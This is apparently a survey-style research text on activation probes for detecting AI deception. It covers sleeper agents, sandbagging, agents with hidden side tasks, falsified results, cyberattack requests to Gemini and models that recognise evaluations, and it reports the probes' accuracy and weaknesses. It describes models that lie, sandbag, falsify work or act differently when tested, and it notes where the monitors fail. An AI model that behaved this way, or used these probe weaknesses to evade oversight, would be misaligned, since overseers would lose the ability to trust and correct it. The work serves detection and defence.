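An audit is easier when the auditor knows what kind of behaviour to look for. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes for sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave well until some trigger appears. They needed only one pair of examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "yes" and answered "no". They subtracted the model's activation for "yes" from its activation for "no". The resulting direction could be used to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, although they had not used the trigger to build the probe.

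In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research looked for a wider range of deception in Llama 3.3 70B. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they compared logistic regression, difference-in-means and probes on SAE features, and logistic regression did best on situations missing from the training data, in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged on safety tests. Kumar's *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives their AUC as 0.999.

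Kumar then tested how well results like this hold up, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.998 when trained on questions that the model had to answer either honestly or falsely. The probe for the largest model fell to chance when the model answered in another style, such as a pirate's or a poet's. Adding four styles to the training data brought the average AUC on four other styles back to about 0.98.

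Despite that recovery, the probes may not have learned to detect lies. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had ignored the instruction and given the correct answer, yet the probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. They could equally have detected an intention to deceive or an instruction to deceive.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the instruction from the lie. They told three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks that someone staged the Moon landing, and collected a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. They then placed *both* answers after the character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer gave away which answer was false. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting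 rule and the wrong answer followed it. For example, the rule might ask for square brackets, and the two answers to 7 + 6 would be "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the character's instructions | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
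| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data included examples where the false answer was the obedient one, so its perfect score on the last test is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 in the previous column is better evidence, because its training data contained no characters. The problem and the remedy are the same as for perfect aliasing, where truth and the prescribed answer coincide throughout the training data. But nobody has a complete list of the things that can coincide with truth. In Gemma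 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for such confusions, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instructions.

Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should detect. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on sarcasm, translations of deceptive lines and characters such as a medieval peasant, and counted every alarm as a mistake because nobody was trying to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's false answer as a lie because it contradicts what the default assistant would say, and it could harm a user whether or not the character means to deceive. Because flagging such a character is an error by the first standard and correct by the second, a company has to decide which behaviour it wants to catch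 before it can measure its probe's accuracy.

### More data and larger probes

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They avoided the question of intent by defining their target as a statement that the model believes to be false. They collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. In most, the conversation itself shows whether the last statement is true. For example, if an assistant gives a false answer and the user asks whether it was accurate, answering "yes" is a lie.

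They trained several kinds of probe on this data, from ensembles of linear probes to a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens. They then monitored agents that had been instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "yes" and "no".

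On two sets of such tasks, the best probes reached AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, and cost several orders of magnitude more to run. The differences in AUC are small, and the comparison left out some of the strongest commercial models because they blocked too many requests. On the second set, the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs. The probes worked best when the person using them knew roughly what the agent might be doing.

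Another experiment tested the probes on two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. The denial was true for one and false for the other, and the transcripts looked alike, so a monitor that saw only the text would have had to guess. The transformer probe separated the two models' activations with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving had found probes ineffective in this kind of setting, so the larger dataset and more flexible probes seem to have helped.

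A high AUC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on records of AI agents that had falsified results, and the best probe had an AUC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of harmless turns, it caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and with a 1% threshold it caught only 18.9%. If a harmless run lasted 20 turns and the errors were independent, the 2% threshold would set off an alarm in about a third of such runs. The probes also used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed runs by Gemini, so they could detect signs of falsification in the text but not anything Gemini had represented without writing it down.

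### Probes on a deployed assistant

Google uses probes to protect its assistant Gemini from people seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind them. Like the harmfulness probe, these probes read the user's request. They had to distinguish attacks from ordinary programming and legitimate security work.

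The simplest design averages a linear probe's score over all the tokens in a request. Suppose an attack takes up 50 tokens that each score 5, and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token request the average is 2, well above a threshold of 0. If the same attack sits inside 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average is about −1 and the probe misses it.

Taking the highest score over short stretches of text avoids this dilution, but one of the many stretches in a long request may score high by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected first passes each activation through a small non-linear network. It then computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average.

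| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

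The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The selected probe's weighted error was close to the language model's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the researchers let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

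A linear readout was enough to find long attacks once the researchers changed how they combined its scores. A non-linear probe trained on short requests still missed 88% of long attacks when it used a weighted average over the whole text. So the main problem in this case was not that the concept lacked a direction. Both the selected probe and the language model remained seriously vulnerable to new disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

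### Does the model know it is being tested?

Experts can check the labels on requests for help with cyberattacks, but it is much harder to label whether a model has recognised a test. Such recognition affects how informative any other test result is, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation would look safer than it is.

Developers report on whether models recognise tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. They usually have another AI search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that show the weakness of this method. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of tests, compared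 with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

A model's activations might reveal that it recognises an evaluation even when its text doesn't mention this. Researchers can compute a difference-in-means direction from prompts that describe the user as a real person and prompts that describe the user as an evaluator. Anthropic used such a direction in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers can also steer against such a direction during a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write a certain style of code only when it recognised an evaluation, and steering it towards deployment made it write in that style less often.

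To check these tools, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know, for each prompt, whether the model had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training removed most mentions of testing from the model's reasoning but kept the symbol. They then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using tools built on the original model:

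- ten linear probes, built from contrasting prompts or from reasoning that did or didn't mention a test;
- the Jacobian Lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which estimates which words an activation *h* makes more likely. It multiplies *h* by *J*, a matrix that records how much, on average, each number in the final layer changes with each number in *h*, and converts *Jh* into word scores;
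- an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into it.

| Best version of each tool | Real user conversations | Reasoning questions | Prompts with varied signs of a test | Trigger prompts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

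Even these AUCs are probably too high, because they come from the best of many combinations of tool and text position. The reasoning questions are also a poor test, since the prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without those questions, the medians fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562.

One of Hua and colleagues' directions worked much better for steering than for detection. On a set of harmful requests, the model produced the symbol 5.0% of the time. Steering along the direction raised this to 40.8%, and steering against it lowered it to 0.2%. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%. As a probe, the same direction had a median AUC of 0.485, no better than chance.

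The result may understate what the tools can do. The symbol appeared on almost every multiple-choice question in a general-knowledge test but rarely on harmful requests, although the original model had often remarked in its reasoning that the harmful requests looked like tests of its intentions. The symbol therefore tracks exam-like prompts better than it tracks the model's suspicion of being tested, so a working probe for suspicion could fail to predict it. The extra training may also have moved the directions after the researchers built their probes. But exam questions are an obvious cue, and tools that miss it would probably do worse with subtler ones.

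### Planted behaviour and real behaviour

Nearly all these results depend on behaviour that researchers planted or asked for, because otherwise they wouldn't know the right answer. Planted behaviours can be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a problem that arose during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model which underperforms until it sees a password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms because of its own goals.

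Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. The sandbagging models learned to underperform directly, so they had no plan to reveal in their written reasoning, and possibly no representation of themselves as hiding anything. Cooney, Africa and Irving found evidence that some models trained to lie don't hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If a model doesn't represent a planted goal as its own, its denial of the goal isn't a lie, and a probe is right not to flag it, but the tests would count this as a failure of the probe. The concern applies especially to Llama 3.3 70B, which Sheshadri and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both used.

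Hollinsworth and colleagues label some lies without planting them. If a model makes a false statement when a prompt puts it under pressure, but reliably says the opposite when they remove only the pressure, they conclude that it believed the second answer. Their probes also detected lies in widely used open models that give false answers on politically sensitive subjects under pressure, a behavior that came from the developers' training. The method works only where a model tells the truth in some conditions, so it can't label the denials of a model that has acquired a hidden goal and denies it every time.
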